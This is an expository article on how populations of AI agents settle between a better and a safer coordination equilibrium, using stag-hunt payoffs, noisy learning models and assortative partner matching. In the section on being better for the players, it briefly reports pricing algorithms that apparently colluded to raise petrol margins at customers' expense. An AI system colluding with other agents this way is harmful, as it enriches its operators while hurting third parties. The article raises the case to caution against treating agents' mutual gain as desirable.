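# Equilibrium selection among cooperating AI agents that choose their partners

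## Coordination games with a better and a safer equilibrium

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that studies which of several stable outcomes a group of decision-makers will settle on. Suppose two AI agents from different companies have to pass a job back and forth. Each agent is a language model that can send messages and run other programs on its owner's behalf. Each can write in plain English, which works tolerably with any partner, or adopt a joint protocol, a compact format with fixed rules about who sends what and when. The protocol is faster and causes fewer mistakes, but only if both agents have adopted it. An agent that sends the compact format to a partner without it wastes most of its effort.

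Agora is a communication protocol that lets agents with different designs negotiate documents specifying how they will communicate. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how agents can submit these documents to a database, where other agents retrieve and use them. A new document is presumably of little use to the first agent that adopts it and much more useful once most of its partners have it. So a population of agents might never switch from English to a better protocol, even if every agent would gain from the switch.

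### The running game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines an equilibrium as strict if it is the only best response to itself, so any player who changes alone gets a lower payoff.

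Choosing between the two protocols is a small game of this kind. The actions are traditionally called stag and hare, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here, stag is the compact protocol and hare is plain English.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays stag | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays hare | 3 | 4 |

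Each number is the payoff to the agent whose action labels the row. The partner's payoff comes from the same table with the roles swapped. The payoffs are a = 4 (hare meets hare), b = 5 (stag meets stag), c = 3 (hare meets stag) and d = 1 (stag meets hare). Hare is worth a little more here when both agents play it, because English is also a protocol and works best when both use it. In the usual stag hunt, hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does.

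If the partner plays stag, stag yields 5 and hare 3. If the partner plays hare, hare yields 4 and stag 1. Both matching pairs are therefore strict equilibria. A game in which players do best by matching each other is called a coordination game. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent plays stag with probability 0.6, but it yields each of them only 3.4 and is fragile. If the partner becomes even slightly more likely to play stag, stag becomes the better choice, and if the partner becomes slightly less likely to, hare does. When a whole population plays the same action and no one gains by changing alone, the population has a convention.

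The simplest way for coordination to fail is for agents to follow different conventions, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American practice of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian practice of yielding to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but greater skill at following its own rule would not have helped, because the two rules clashed. Neither driving rule is better, so the only possible failure is a mismatch. In the running game, a population can also fail by coordinating on the worse equilibrium.

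### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The concept of equilibrium is not enough to select between all stag and all hare. In the standard argument, as van Damme sets it out, a theory of rational play recommends one action to each player, and the players know the theory. The recommended actions must then form a Nash equilibrium, or some player would have a reason to ignore the recommendation. All stag and all hare are both Nash equilibria, and both are strict, so requiring strictness doesn't help either.

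John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two further criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the running game, all stag is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 5 rather than 4.

Risk dominance compares what a player loses by deviating alone. At all hare, an agent that switches to stag drops from 4 to 1 and loses 3. At all stag, an agent that switches to hare drops from 5 to 3 and loses 2. Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 for all hare and 2 × 2 = 4 for all stag, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. (Why a product? In games where the players' payoffs differ, it makes the comparison independent of the units in which either player counts. Doubling one player's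 payoffs doubles both products.)

In a symmetric game like this one the criterion has a more intuitive reading. Let p be the probability that the partner plays stag. Then

- stag pays 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average;
- hare pays 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p on average.

Stag and hare have the same expected payoff when the partner plays stag with probability p = 0.6, and stag is the better reply only when p is higher. Hare is the safer choice in the sense that an agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and therefore sets p at one half, expects 3.5 from hare and 3 from stag.

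In symbols, the threshold is (a − d) / ((a − d) + (b − c)), so it depends only on the two deviation losses. Raising the payoff of a successful stag from 5 to 6, or of a failed stag from 1 to 2, would lower the threshold to one half, where neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. By this measure, when someone designs a protocol, improving the fallback for when a partner doesn't support it helps as much as an equal improvement in how well the protocol works.

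Payoff dominance compares how well off the players are at each equilibrium, while risk dominance compares their incentives to stay there. To see the difference, suppose every agent received a bonus of 2 whenever its partner played hare. The entries in the right-hand column of the table would rise to 3 and 6. No agent's best response would change, because its own choice doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus, and the threshold would stay at 0.6. But each agent would now get 6 if all played hare and 5 if all played stag, so hare, which was already risk-dominant, would become payoff-dominant too.

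Game theorists sometimes express those incentives with a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a switching player's payoff. For the running game, the potential can be 3 for all hare, 2 for all stag and 0 for a mismatch. Agents who each pursue their own payoff then behave as if they were trying to increase the potential, which has its higher peak at all hare and its lower peak at all stag. Van Damme notes that the maximisers of such a function, where it exists, form a well-defined refinement of Nash equilibrium.

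When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten (1988) gave priority to payoff dominance. The argument for this is that two rational players can both see from the table that all stag is better for both, and each can expect the other to see it. But an agent should play stag only if it is more than 60% confident that its partner will too. The partner needs the same confidence in the agent, and nothing in the table gives either of them that confidence before the other has it. Harsanyi's *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) reversed the priority. It measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy and derives from these measures a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge.

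Neither criterion reliably predicts what people do. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports on a laboratory game with two strict equilibria. One was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action.

Agents can often coordinate by talking before they play. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents share the same preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying or deviating. The agents in the running game don't share preferences over every outcome, but an announcement of stag is still believable. An agent that secretly means to play hare gets 3 if its partner plays stag and 4 if its partner plays hare, so it has no reason to talk its partner into stag. If c were 4.5 instead of 3, it would have a reason, and its announcement would be much less believable. Hammond and colleagues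 mention that talking may not be an option when decisions are split-second or communicating takes too many resources. It also comes too late if agents have to install a protocol before they meet, and an agreement between two agents doesn't change what the rest of the population plays.

Another approach studies how players learn over time instead of what a rational pair ought to do. Nash had suggested that equilibria could arise among short-sighted players who learn through repeated play. In models of this kind, no one selects an equilibrium. Researchers instead look for the convention that a population of error-prone learners follows most of the time in the long run, which is called the stochastically stable convention.

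### Better for the players

Payoff dominance ranks outcomes only by the players' payoffs. Two stag agents earn a total of 10 when they meet, and two hare agents earn 8. If the stag protocol also reduced a third party's payoff by more than 2 per meeting, the "better" equilibrium would be worse overall, but the agents' payoffs would not reflect that loss.

Petrol prices in Germany, where stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, show how this can happen. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their pricing to collude, at the expense of drivers. We can't tell from margins alone whether the stations were playing anything like a stag hunt. But the margins show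 that sellers can do well together while their customers lose, so showing that partner choice leads agents to the payoff-dominant equilibrium doesn't show that this outcome is desirable.

### Four ways of determining partners

So far we have taken each agent's partner as given. In a population, the effect of the 0.6 threshold depends on what determines who meets whom.

With random assignment, every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so the probability of meeting a stag player is the share of stag players among the others. If that share is 55%, stag pays 3.2 and hare 3.45, so agents do better by switching to hare, which makes stag even less attractive. At 65%, stag pays 3.6 and hare 3.35, so agents do better by switching to stag. An orchestrator (an agent that hands out parts of a task to other agents) that draws its workers blindly from a pool comes close to random assignment.

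A matching rule can pair similar agents more often than chance would. For example, an operator might route agents with the same software version to each other. Stag agents then meet other stag agents more often than the population share would suggest, and hare agents meet them less often, even though neither type has chosen its partners.

Agents can also choose individual links, proposing a connection to one agent and dropping another, so they can refuse a partner who plays the wrong action. An agent's total payoff also depends on how many partners it keeps and how much it loses by maintaining each link, which the table leaves out.

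Agents can also choose a group, such as a marketplace or a platform, and take whatever partners they find there. A stag player can leave a group full of hare players, but it can't stop a hare player from following it to the next one.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys economic research on coordination games in which payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict. It covers players who interact with the whole population, interact with only a small part of it, move between locations, or form their own networks.

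### AI agents that pick other agents

This matters in practice because developers are building systems in which AI agents do some of the choosing of partners, though people still often decide in advance which agents work together.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) in 2025 and later contributed it to a project under the Linux Foundation. An agent that offers services through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, the protocols it supports and its security requirements. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a user gives an orchestrator a task and one or more addresses. The orchestrator requests the cards at those addresses, and its language model reads their text and decides whether to call on each agent. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes the client agent selecting an interface whose protocol version and security requirements it can satisfy, which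 is about as close as a deployed standard comes to choosing a partner by its protocol.

How freely an agent can choose partners depends on where it gets their addresses. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) observes that the A2A specification does not define how agents find each other's cards, and in practice the shortlist may come from a curated registry or someone's configuration file. By contrast, the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a "search engine protocol" through which any agent can look up others. Specifications establish what the software allows, but they don't show how often agents in everyday use choose among rival partners.

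Experiments get further on that point. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a Claude agent each, with $100 to spend, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings in an office chat channel for a week. The agents posted listings, looked for matches and haggled, with no human intervention once trading had begun. In the run whose deals were honored with real goods, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, in natural language and "without a prebaked negotiation protocol". Still, an agent that approaches another to buy a snowboard is choosing the snowboard at least as much as the trading partner.

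*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent writes its own search query, decides which of the resulting businesses to contact, and pays the one it prefers. Most of the models tested contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, and all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received.

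We also can't assume that agents prefer partners like themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a host agent chose one of six partners that differed only in personality. Hosts with a personality of their own picked the partner who shared it in 25 of 225 trials (11.1%), compared with about 16.7% expected by chance. However, the experiment used a single model, and it didn't reward hosts for matching personalities, whereas the running game rewards agents for matching protocols.

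## Noisy learning when partners are assigned at random

Suppose 101 agents play the running game with randomly assigned partners, revise their actions from time to time and never make mistakes. Because of the 60% threshold, a population that starts with 70 stag players ends at all stag, one that starts with 50 ends at all hare, and both stay there. The outcome depends on the starting point, so learning alone doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the population reaches.

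Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* got around this by assuming that agents never stop making mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which the more successful action spreads while random mutations keep changing some agents' actions. Peyton Young's paper studied agents who make mistakes and know only part of what others have done. In both models, if mistakes are rare enough, a population playing a game like this one spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever it started.

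### Learning with errors

A simple version of the model has three steps, which repeat every period.

1. One agent, drawn at random, gets the chance to revise its action.
2. It works out its best response to what the others played last period.
3. With probability 1 − ε it plays that best response, and with probability ε it makes an error and plays the other action.

Letting several agents revise in the same period doesn't change which convention wins in this game, as long as some agents sometimes don't revise. If everyone always revises at once, play can cycle. In a two-player example from Yildiz's *Learning*, a mismatched pair swaps actions forever because each player switches to the other's previous action.

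These agents are short-sighted because they respond to last period's play and ignore that others will revise their choices too. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) defends this assumption as a baseline for large populations, where one individual can rarely change the course of events within a reasonable time. He makes an exception for small, close-knit groups, where a prominent member may be able to start a new norm by example.

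The probabilities for the next period depend only on the current number of stag players, so the process is a Markov chain. Without errors, the chain has two states it never leaves, all stag and all hare. With errors, it can get from any state to any other, so by a standard theorem the share of time it spends in each state converges to a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting point.

In a population of three agents, if one plays stag, half of each hare player's possible partners play stag. That is below the threshold, so hare is the best response for everyone. If two play stag, the hare player's best response is to switch to stag, because both its possible partners play stag. Each stag player's best response is to switch to hare, because only one of its two possible partners plays stag. So the population needs at least two errors to get from all hare to all stag, but one error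 can be enough to get it from all stag to all hare.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hare | 67.5% | 96.1% |
| One stag player | 22.5% | 2.9% |
| Two stag players | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| All stag | 7.5% | 1.0% |

The entries are long-run shares of time. The odds of all stag against all hare are exactly ε / (1 − ε), so all stag's share shrinks toward zero as errors become rarer. All hare is the only stochastically stable state, meaning the only one that keeps a positive share of time as ε goes to zero.

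### Sixty errors against forty

With 101 agents, the same reasoning requires more mistakes. If everyone starts at hare and 60 agents switch to stag by mistake, each remaining hare player has 60 stag players among its 100 possible partners and is indifferent. If we count a tie as a possible switch, the population can then move to all stag without another error. Moving from all stag to all hare takes 40 mistakes, because each remaining stag player then has 60 stag players among its possible partners and is again indifferent.

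So the probability of leaving all hare in a given stretch of time is proportional to ε⁶⁰, and that of leaving all stag is proportional to ε⁴⁰. In the long run the population moves from hare to stag as often as it moves back, so the time spent at all stag, multiplied by ε⁴⁰, must be of the same order as the time spent at all hare, multiplied by ε⁶⁰. The odds of all stag against all hare are therefore of order ε²⁰.

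When one agent revises at a time, we can calculate the odds of all stag against all hare exactly. An agent whose switch moves the population between z and z + 1 stag players sees z stag players among the other 100, whichever way it switches. If z is below 60, switching to stag is an error and switching to hare is not, so the step multiplies the odds by ε / (1 − ε). If z is above 60, the step multiplies them by the inverse. There are 60 steps of the first kind, 40 of the second and one tie, so the odds are (ε / (1 − ε))²⁰. (The number of agents available to switch also differs from step to step, but those differences cancel over the whole path.) With an error rate of 10%, all hare is favoured by about 12 billion billion to one. A tenth of the agents are playing stag at any moment, but the population almost never gets near all stag.

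This way of finding the long-run outcome is called error counting. A move that follows the best response counts as zero errors, and a move against it counts as one. Only the path with the fewest errors matters in the limit, because each extra error makes a path less likely by a further factor of ε. With two conventions, it is enough to compare the fewest errors needed to leave each one. With more than two, the usual method is to find, for each convention, the set of paths that leads there from all the others with the fewest total errors, and then pick the convention with the lowest total.

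The number of errors needed to leave each equilibrium depends only on the threshold, not on the fact that 5 is more than 4. About 60% of the population must err to leave all hare, but only about 40% to leave all stag. The bonus from the previous section, which made every agent better off whenever its partner played hare, would change neither number. This is why random matching selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when every agent would prefer the other one.

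Young's agents have less information. Each best-responds to a sample of recent plays. As Shalizi explains in a review of Young's later book, the population has a convention when everyone has been making the same move for as long as anyone can remember. An agent that samples ten plays must see six stag errors to abandon hare, but only four hare errors to abandon stag. Hare is again harder to abandon, but six errors are much more likely than 60, which affects how long a population takes to change convention, as a later section discusses.

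### Errors that depend on what they cost

With uniform errors, an agent is as likely to make a mistake that costs it 3 as one that costs it almost nothing. Logit choice, which Lawrence Blume brought into this literature in 1993, drops that assumption. If stag has expected payoff U(S) and hare U(H), the agent plays stag with probability

exp(U(S)/η) / [exp(U(S)/η) + exp(U(H)/η)],

where η is the level of noise. At η = 1, an agent in an all-hare population plays stag 4.7% of the time, because it would lose 3 by doing so. An agent in an all-stag population plays hare 11.9% of the time, because it would lose only 2.

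The likelihood of a path now depends on the sum of the payoff losses along it. With 101 agents, the first agent to choose stag by mistake in an all-hare population loses 3, the second loses 2.95, and so on down to 0.05 for the sixtieth, for a total of 91.5. In an all-stag population, the losses from choosing hare by mistake start at 2 and also shrink to 0.05, for a total of 41. The difference is 50.5, so the odds of all stag against all hare are exp(−50.5/η).

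We can get the same number from the potential in the previous section. The 101 agents form 5,050 pairs, and each pair contributes 3 to the potential at all hare and 2 at all stag. The gap is 5,050, or 50.5 once we average each agent's payoff over its 100 possible partners. Logit agents therefore spend most of their time at all hare, the higher peak, although noise occasionally moves them to states with lower potential.

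Uniform and logit errors select the same convention here for a general reason. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, compares each state with its mirror image, in which stag players and hare players trade places. Suppose z of an agent's 100 possible partners have already left the convention by mistake. An agent who follows them loses 3 − 0.05z if the convention is hare and 2 − 0.05z if it is stag, so the loss from leaving stag is smaller by 1 at every step. All hare is therefore stochastically stable under any rule on which an error's probability depends only on the agent's own loss and never rises with it. The rule can differ between agents. Newton shows that the result still holds when some agents make uniform errors and others make logit errors, or when agents alternate between the two. It also holds on fixed networks of partners, although on some of them, such as stars with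 uniform errors, all stag can be stochastically stable too.

The phrase "the agent's own loss" matters because Newton also considers agents who care about what their choice does to others. In the running game, stag is the considerate action. Against a partner equally likely to play either action, an agent that plays stag gives its partner 4 on average, and one that plays hare gives it 2.5. Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times its partner's. It then prefers stag when the share of stag players exceeds (3 + λ) / (5 + 5λ). This threshold is 0.6 at λ = 0, as before, and 0.5 at λ = 1/3. At λ = 1, where agents weigh their partner's payoff equally with their own, it is 0.4. These agents would need 40 errors to leave all hare and 60 to leave all stag, so they would settle on stag. Risk dominance still determines the outcome if it is applied to the payoffs that the agents maximise.

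### Copying what worked

Agents may copy whoever did well instead of calculating best responses. In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied a population of such agents, who pair off at random and tend to adopt the action that earned the highest average payoff. If the population is large enough, it settles on the payoff-dominant convention.

Suppose 100 agents all play hare, everyone has a partner, and two agents switch to stag by mistake. If those two meet, they each earn 5 while everyone else earns 4, so any agent that revises will copy them. If stag players keep meeting one another in the next few rounds, which is unlikely but requires no further errors, stag spreads to everyone. Two errors are therefore enough to move the population from all hare to all stag.

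Leaving all stag takes 34 errors, compared with two to leave all hare, so the population settles on stag. Hare can earn more on average only if enough hare players meet stag players and lower the stag average. Even when every hare player is paired with a stag player, 33 hare players are too few, because hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 3.03. With 34, hare still earns 3 but stag earns 2.94.

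Imitation favours stag here because agents copy on the basis of a single lucky meeting. When the only two stag players meet each other, everyone sees what stag can yield, and for that round nobody sees how badly it does against hare. Suppose instead that the same 100 agents compare average payoffs after everyone has played everyone else. Two stag players among hare players would then earn barely more than 1 on average, and nobody would copy them. It would take 61 errors for stag to look more successful in an all-hare population, but only 40 for hare to look more successful in an all-stag one, so the population would again end up at all hare.

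In 2008, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer obtained the payoff-dominant convention with another imitative rule, in which agents copy the best performer they can see. Newton points out that such results rely on particular assumptions about who meets whom and whose payoffs each agent compares, and he warns that these assumptions are "not innocuous". His own theorem on copying the best performer holds for a much wider range of arrangements, but it requires the winning action to be both payoff-dominant and maximin. An action is maximin if its worst payoff is higher than the other action's. The theorem does not apply to the running game, because stag is payoff-dominant but hare is maximin. Hare never earns less than 3, while stag can earn as little as 1.

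### Errors that depend on how things are going

An agent that has been doing well may have little reason to try something new. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019), in *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes*, model this with agents that calculate best responses but sometimes make mistakes. The more an agent earned in the past, the faster its error probability goes to zero. They borrow the idea from biology, where organisms in poor condition have higher mutation rates.

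One might expect this to favour stag always, since stag players earn the most and should make the fewest mistakes. In the model it depends on how long pairs last. Let δ be the probability that an agent's next partner is someone new, and suppose that an agent that earned π last round makes an error with probability ε to the power π. (Bilancini and Boncinelli's rule is more general, but this version is enough to show the mechanism.)

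If δ is below 0.4, one error can undo either convention. When an agent in an all-hare population plays stag by mistake, its partner will meet it again with probability above 0.6, so the partner's best response is stag. If the partner revises first, the two become a stag pair. After the pair breaks up, its members meet hare players and the same thing can happen again, so one mistake can spread stag to the whole population. Hare can spread through an all-stag population in the same way. The first mistake has probability ε⁴ for a hare player, who has been earning 4, and ε⁵ for a stag player, who has been earning 5. The population is therefore less likely to leave all stag than all hare, and it plays stag in the long run. Under logit choice, the first agent to err would lose 3 at all hare and 2 at all stag, so the same long-lasting pairs would lead to hare.

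If δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the partner of a lone stag player no longer switches to stag, because it is too likely to meet a hare player next. But the partner of a lone hare player still switches to hare. Only hare can spread from one error, so a large population settles on hare.

If δ is above 0.6, neither action spreads from a single error, so changing the convention takes many errors. A stag player who meets someone playing hare by mistake earns 1 and then errs with probability ε, while a hare player who meets someone playing stag by mistake still earns 3 and errs with probability ε³. One error therefore leads to another much more easily in an all-stag population, and hare is selected again.

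Bilancini and Boncinelli find the same three regimes in general. Long-lasting pairs lead to the payoff-dominant convention, and pairs of intermediate length lead to the risk-dominant one. When partners change very often, the maximin convention emerges if error rates are sensitive enough to payoffs, and the risk-dominant one emerges otherwise. The maximin convention can emerge even in a game where stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so frequent reshuffling can do more damage when errors depend on payoffs than when they are uniform.

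### Agents who like or dislike risk

So far the agents have compared average payoffs. Stag is a gamble between 5 and 1, and hare is a much smaller gamble between 3 and 4, so an agent's attitude to risk ought to matter. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with the entropic risk measure. For an uncertain payoff R, it is

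(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average over what the partner might do. When β is close to zero this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore rewards uncertainty, and the agent is risk-seeking. A negative β penalises uncertainty, and the agent is risk-averse. At β = 0 we are back to the plain average.

When a partner is equally likely to play stag or hare, a risk-neutral agent values stag at 3 and hare at 3.5. An agent with β = 0.5 values stag at 3.87 and hare at 3.56, and one with β = −0.5 values them at 2.13 and 3.44. Hare's value changes little with β because its payoff depends little on what the partner plays.

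Setting the two values equal gives the share of stag players above which stag is the better reply:

[exp(4β) − exp(β)] / [exp(5β) − exp(3β) + exp(4β) − exp(β)].

With 101 agents and uniform errors, the error counts follow as before.

| β | Stag is better above | Errors to leave all hare | Errors to leave all stag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 (risk-averse) | 77% | 77 | 24 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 60% | 60 | 40 |
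| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 43% | 43 | 58 |

The threshold passes one half at a β of about 0.28. The population settles on stag above that value and on hare below it. With logit choice, the switch comes at about 0.42, so mildly risk-seeking agents with a β between these two values would settle on stag if their errors were uniform and on hare if errors that lose more payoff were rarer.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in any symmetric two-action coordination game where one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin. A sufficiently large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium above a single cut-off and the maximin one below it. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, the population selects it whatever the agents' attitude to risk. In the running game, all stag would be both if the payoff to a failed stag rose from 1 to, say, 3.5,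 above the 3 that a hare player gets against a stag player.

Every agent in this population has the same β. Mohammadi and colleagues also consider games between two populations with different attitudes to risk, but for logit choice they determine which equilibrium is selected only when one is both payoff-dominant and maximin.

### Can the right error rates select anything?

The predictions now depend on how agents make mistakes. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if error rates can vary freely from state to state, adding errors rules out none of the long-run distributions that a learning process could have without them. Examples of such distributions are all stag forever, all hare forever, or a 70:30 mixture of the two. For any one of them, there are error rates, one for each state and all going to zero, that make the long-run distribution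 of the process with errors approach it.

Their example has the same 60:40 split as the running game, so we can use our own numbers. Let the error rate be ε when hare is the better action and ε to the power α when stag is. The probability of leaving all hare is still of order ε⁶⁰, but the probability of leaving all stag is now of order ε to the power 40α. If α is above 1.5, all stag is the harder convention to leave, and it is stochastically stable. Bergin and Lipman don't think this difference in error rates is far-fetched. Everyone earns the highest payoff in the game at all stag, so agents have little reason to experiment there, whereas at all hare they might well experiment in the hope of reaching something better.

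The result in the limit depends on the two error rates shrinking at different speeds. If one is always a fixed multiple of the other, the error counts stay at 60 and 40 and all hare wins as before. Bergin and Lipman accept that someone who thinks all errors should vanish at the same speed could therefore call the 1993 result quite robust.

This defence works only in the limit. Suppose agents make errors a tenth as often when stag is the better action. The odds of all stag against all hare are then about (100ε)²⁰, which goes to zero as ε does, as the theory implies. But at ε = 1% the two conventions are about equally common, and at ε = 2% all stag is more than a million times as common as all hare. Since a real population's error rate is above zero, a difference in error rates that doesn't affect the limit can still determine which convention the population follows most of the time.

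Bergin and Lipman offer two readings of their theorem. Either it is futile to use errors to choose between equilibria, or we need to explain why agents make errors so that we can judge which error rates are reasonable. Most later work follows the second reading. Young lists inattention, experimentation, idiosyncratic beliefs and unobserved payoff shocks as reasons for deviating from a best response. These reasons suggest different error rules. Inattention could plausibly affect any decision, which suggests uniform errors. Unobserved payoff shocks are more likely to change a close decision than a lopsided one, which suggests something like logit. If errors are experiments, agents who are doing badly should make more of them.

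Uniform errors also have some theoretical support. Bilancini and Boncinelli report that Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull (2002) let agents reduce their error probability through effort. As the effort required becomes vanishingly small, error rates in all states go to zero at the same speed. So the 1993 prediction still holds even when agents have reason to be more careful in some states than in others.

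Evidence from people, which Bilancini and Boncinelli also review, doesn't support uniform errors. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax ran a laboratory coordination game on networks and found that the vast majority of decisions were short-sighted best responses. Their subjects deviated less often when deviating would lose them more, as logit choice predicts, and more often when their recent payoffs had fallen, as condition-dependent mistakes predict. In an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary, the chance of a deviation fell as the payoff from the best response rose, but didn't depend on what the deviation would have earned. That fits condition-dependent mistakes better than logit, although neither experiment was designed to test condition dependence directly. In the running game, the difference between these two rules matters only if partners stay together, because both lead to hare when partners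 change every round.

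## Matching like with like

Suppose an orchestrator sends half of each agent's jobs to a partner that uses the same protocol and the other half to a partner drawn at random. If 60% of the agents play stag, a stag agent meets another stag agent in all of its same-protocol jobs and 60% of its random ones, or 80% of its jobs overall. A hare agent meets a stag agent only in its random jobs, which comes to 30% overall. If all partners were drawn at random, both figures would be 60%.

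The difference between the two figures, 80% − 30% = 50%, is the fraction of jobs for which the orchestrator looks at the protocol. This fraction is the assortativity, r = 0.5. An agent meets its own kind with probability r and a randomly chosen agent with probability 1 − r. If the share of stag players is x, a stag player meets another stag player with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a hare player meets a stag player with probability (1 − r)x. Matching is random when r = 0, and the two kinds never meet when r = 1.

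The idea comes from biology. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, follows Alan Grafen's approach, in which individuals are more likely to interact with others who use the same strategy, for instance because they are relatives. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, used non-random encounters to explain how a social behaviour can get started, which is hard to account for if its first few carriers meet others at random. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) then defined an index of assortativity and showed how it relates to Hamilton's theory of kin selection.

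Bergstrom's index is the gap we started with, the probability that a player of one type meets that type minus the probability that a player of the other type meets the first. *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) explains why this agrees with the definition of r above. Every meeting of a stag player with a hare player is also a meeting of a hare player with a stag player, so counting these meetings from either side must give the same number. The gap and the share of stag players therefore determine each meeting probability.

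### A different game with random matching

Assortative matching doesn't need a new theory of learning. As Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, show, a constant r gives every action the same average payoff as random matching in a game with modified payoffs. Each new entry is r times what the action earns against itself, plus 1 − r times the old entry. The payoffs for stag against stag and hare against hare therefore stay as they are, and the other two change:

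- stag against hare pays rb + (1 − r)d, which is 1 + 4r in the running game;
- hare against stag pays ra + (1 − r)c, which is 3 + r.

At r = 0.5, the running game becomes this one.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays stag | 5 | 3 |
| Agent plays hare | 3.5 | 4 |

An agent that switches to stag while all the others play hare now loses 1 instead of 3, and an agent that switches to hare while all the others play stag loses 1.5 instead of 2. Assortment reduces the loss from leaving either convention, but it reduces the loss from leaving hare much more, because a stag player gains 4 by meeting a stag player instead of a hare player, while a hare player gains only 1 by meeting a hare player instead of a stag player.

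To find the r at which the balance tips, consider a population split evenly between the two actions. An agent meets its own kind with probability (1 + r)/2 and the other kind with probability (1 − r)/2. When agents meet their own kind, stag players do better than hare players by b − a. When they meet the other kind, stag players do worse by c − d. Stag is the better action in this population, and therefore risk-dominant in the modified game, if (1 + r)(b − a) is greater than (1 − r)(c − d). Rearranging gives

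r > [(c − d) − (b − a)] / [(c − d) + (b − a)].

In the running game, c − d is 2 and b − a is 1, so the critical value is 1/3. At that value, agents in the evenly split population meet their own kind two-thirds of the time. An advantage of 1 two-thirds of the time exactly offsets a disadvantage of 2 one-third of the time.

The table below gives worked examples for other values of r, not measurements of any real population. The last two columns show the number of errors among 101 agents, counted as before.

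| Assortativity r | Share of stag players above which stag pays | Errors to leave all hare | Errors to leave all stag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 55 | 45 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Above r = 0.75, all hare is no longer an equilibrium. At r = 0.8, for example, an agent surrounded by hare players would expect 4.2 from stag and 4 from hare. By contrast, raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers the required share by only five percentage points, and the population still settles on hare.

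Logit errors give the same critical value. The odds of all stag against all hare are exp(−50.5/η) under random matching and exp(−50.5(1 − 3r)/η) with assortativity, so they are even at r = 1/3. But assortativity also makes agents deviate from stag more often, because they lose less payoff by doing so. At η = 1, an agent in an all-stag population plays hare 18.2% of the time when r = 0.5, compared with 11.9% under random matching.

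The critical value depends on how well off the players are at each convention, unlike risk dominance under random matching. The earlier bonus of 2 for every agent whose partner plays hare changed nobody's best response when partners were random. With assortment, an agent that plays hare meets more hare players and so collects the bonus more often. Strong assortment favours whichever action earns more against itself, and with the bonus that is hare, since all hare pays 6 and all stag pays 5. An agent that leaves all stag loses 2 − 3r, which reaches zero at r = 2/3, while an agent that leaves all hare loses 3 − 2r, which stays positive even at r = 1.

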